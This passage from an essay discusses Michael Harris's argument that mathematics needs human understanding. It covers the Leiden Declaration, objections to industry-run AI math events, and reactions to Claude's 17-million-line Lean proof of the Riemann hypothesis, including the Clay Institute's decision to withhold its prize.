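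Other mathematicians have made the charge about publicity more bluntly. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) objected to a Caltech event where participants would try to solve open problems by prompting language models, with $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its signatories wrote that companies "see research mathematics as an advertising opportunity" and leave mathematicians to check and explain the results without pay or credit.

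Harris helped write the Leiden Declaration, an attempt to set terms before matters reached this point. It makes recommendations for individual mathematicians, mathematical societies, policymakers and the industry. Harris reports that Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and the International Mathematical Union have endorsed it. The drafters had to compromise over what to ask of the industry, but agreed completely that mathematicians should not help develop technology for warfare, oppression, mass surveillance or undermining democracy.

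*Science* called the declaration "a public cry for help". Harris sees it as optimistic, because it assumes mathematicians still have a choice. He points to small projects that use AI to improve human understanding without a commercial product, including one that needed only a hundred-line program on a laptop. The blogger tasmin, in *Mathematicians need to act*, found the declaration intelligent and unobjectionable but thought it did not go far enough. A declaration of principles could not stop AI companies from pursuing famous problems, and within six months Anthropic had a proof of the most famous one.

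### The Riemann proof as a test of his argument

In June Harris wrote that many mathematicians imagined an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a nightmare in which a million-line proof marks the defeat of human understanding. The proof Alpöge released was 17 million lines of Lean. It was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and no ordinary paper came with it. Alpöge had tried to produce a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

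Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the day after it was announced, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it, according to Faisal (2026), in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*. On the day of the announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics had objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. The checks largely answered that objection, but not the association's other complaint, that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the document. This second complaint is close to Harris's argument, though it comes from the association, not from him.

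A proof's length only roughly indicates how hard it is to understand, since Lean spells out small steps that a paper would skip. But Alpöge found his own prose version unreadable too, so Harris's nightmare literally came true in November. Mathematicians may still come to understand the proof by finding a shorter argument within it.

A proof that nobody understands can also be useful. Alpöge's proof covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming it. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller showed that a fast test for whether a number is prime never fails if the generalized hypothesis holds. His argument is short enough for people to read, and it no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

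De Toffoli and Duede go further than Harris. They define a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight, and they think the AI proofs have not met that standard. I find Harris's position easier to defend because he can accept that a proof is correct and still ask what anyone has learned from it. A definition that requires insight also casts doubt on whether the proofs of the Four Color Theorem and Kepler's conjecture count as proofs.

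In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. He compares it to Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which commentators at first took for a mistake. Go players could study that move and work out why it was strong. Number theorists had only begun to do the same for the Riemann proof by early December, and it was not yet clear what they would learn.

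The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), calling the proof historic but withholding the $1 million because its rules require more than formal verification. Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). This strongly supports Harris's claim that mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness, since the institute had no obvious reason to play down the result. Mathematicians in Cambridge also wanted an explanation. On 1 December, ten days after the checkers had established that the hypothesis was true, hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).
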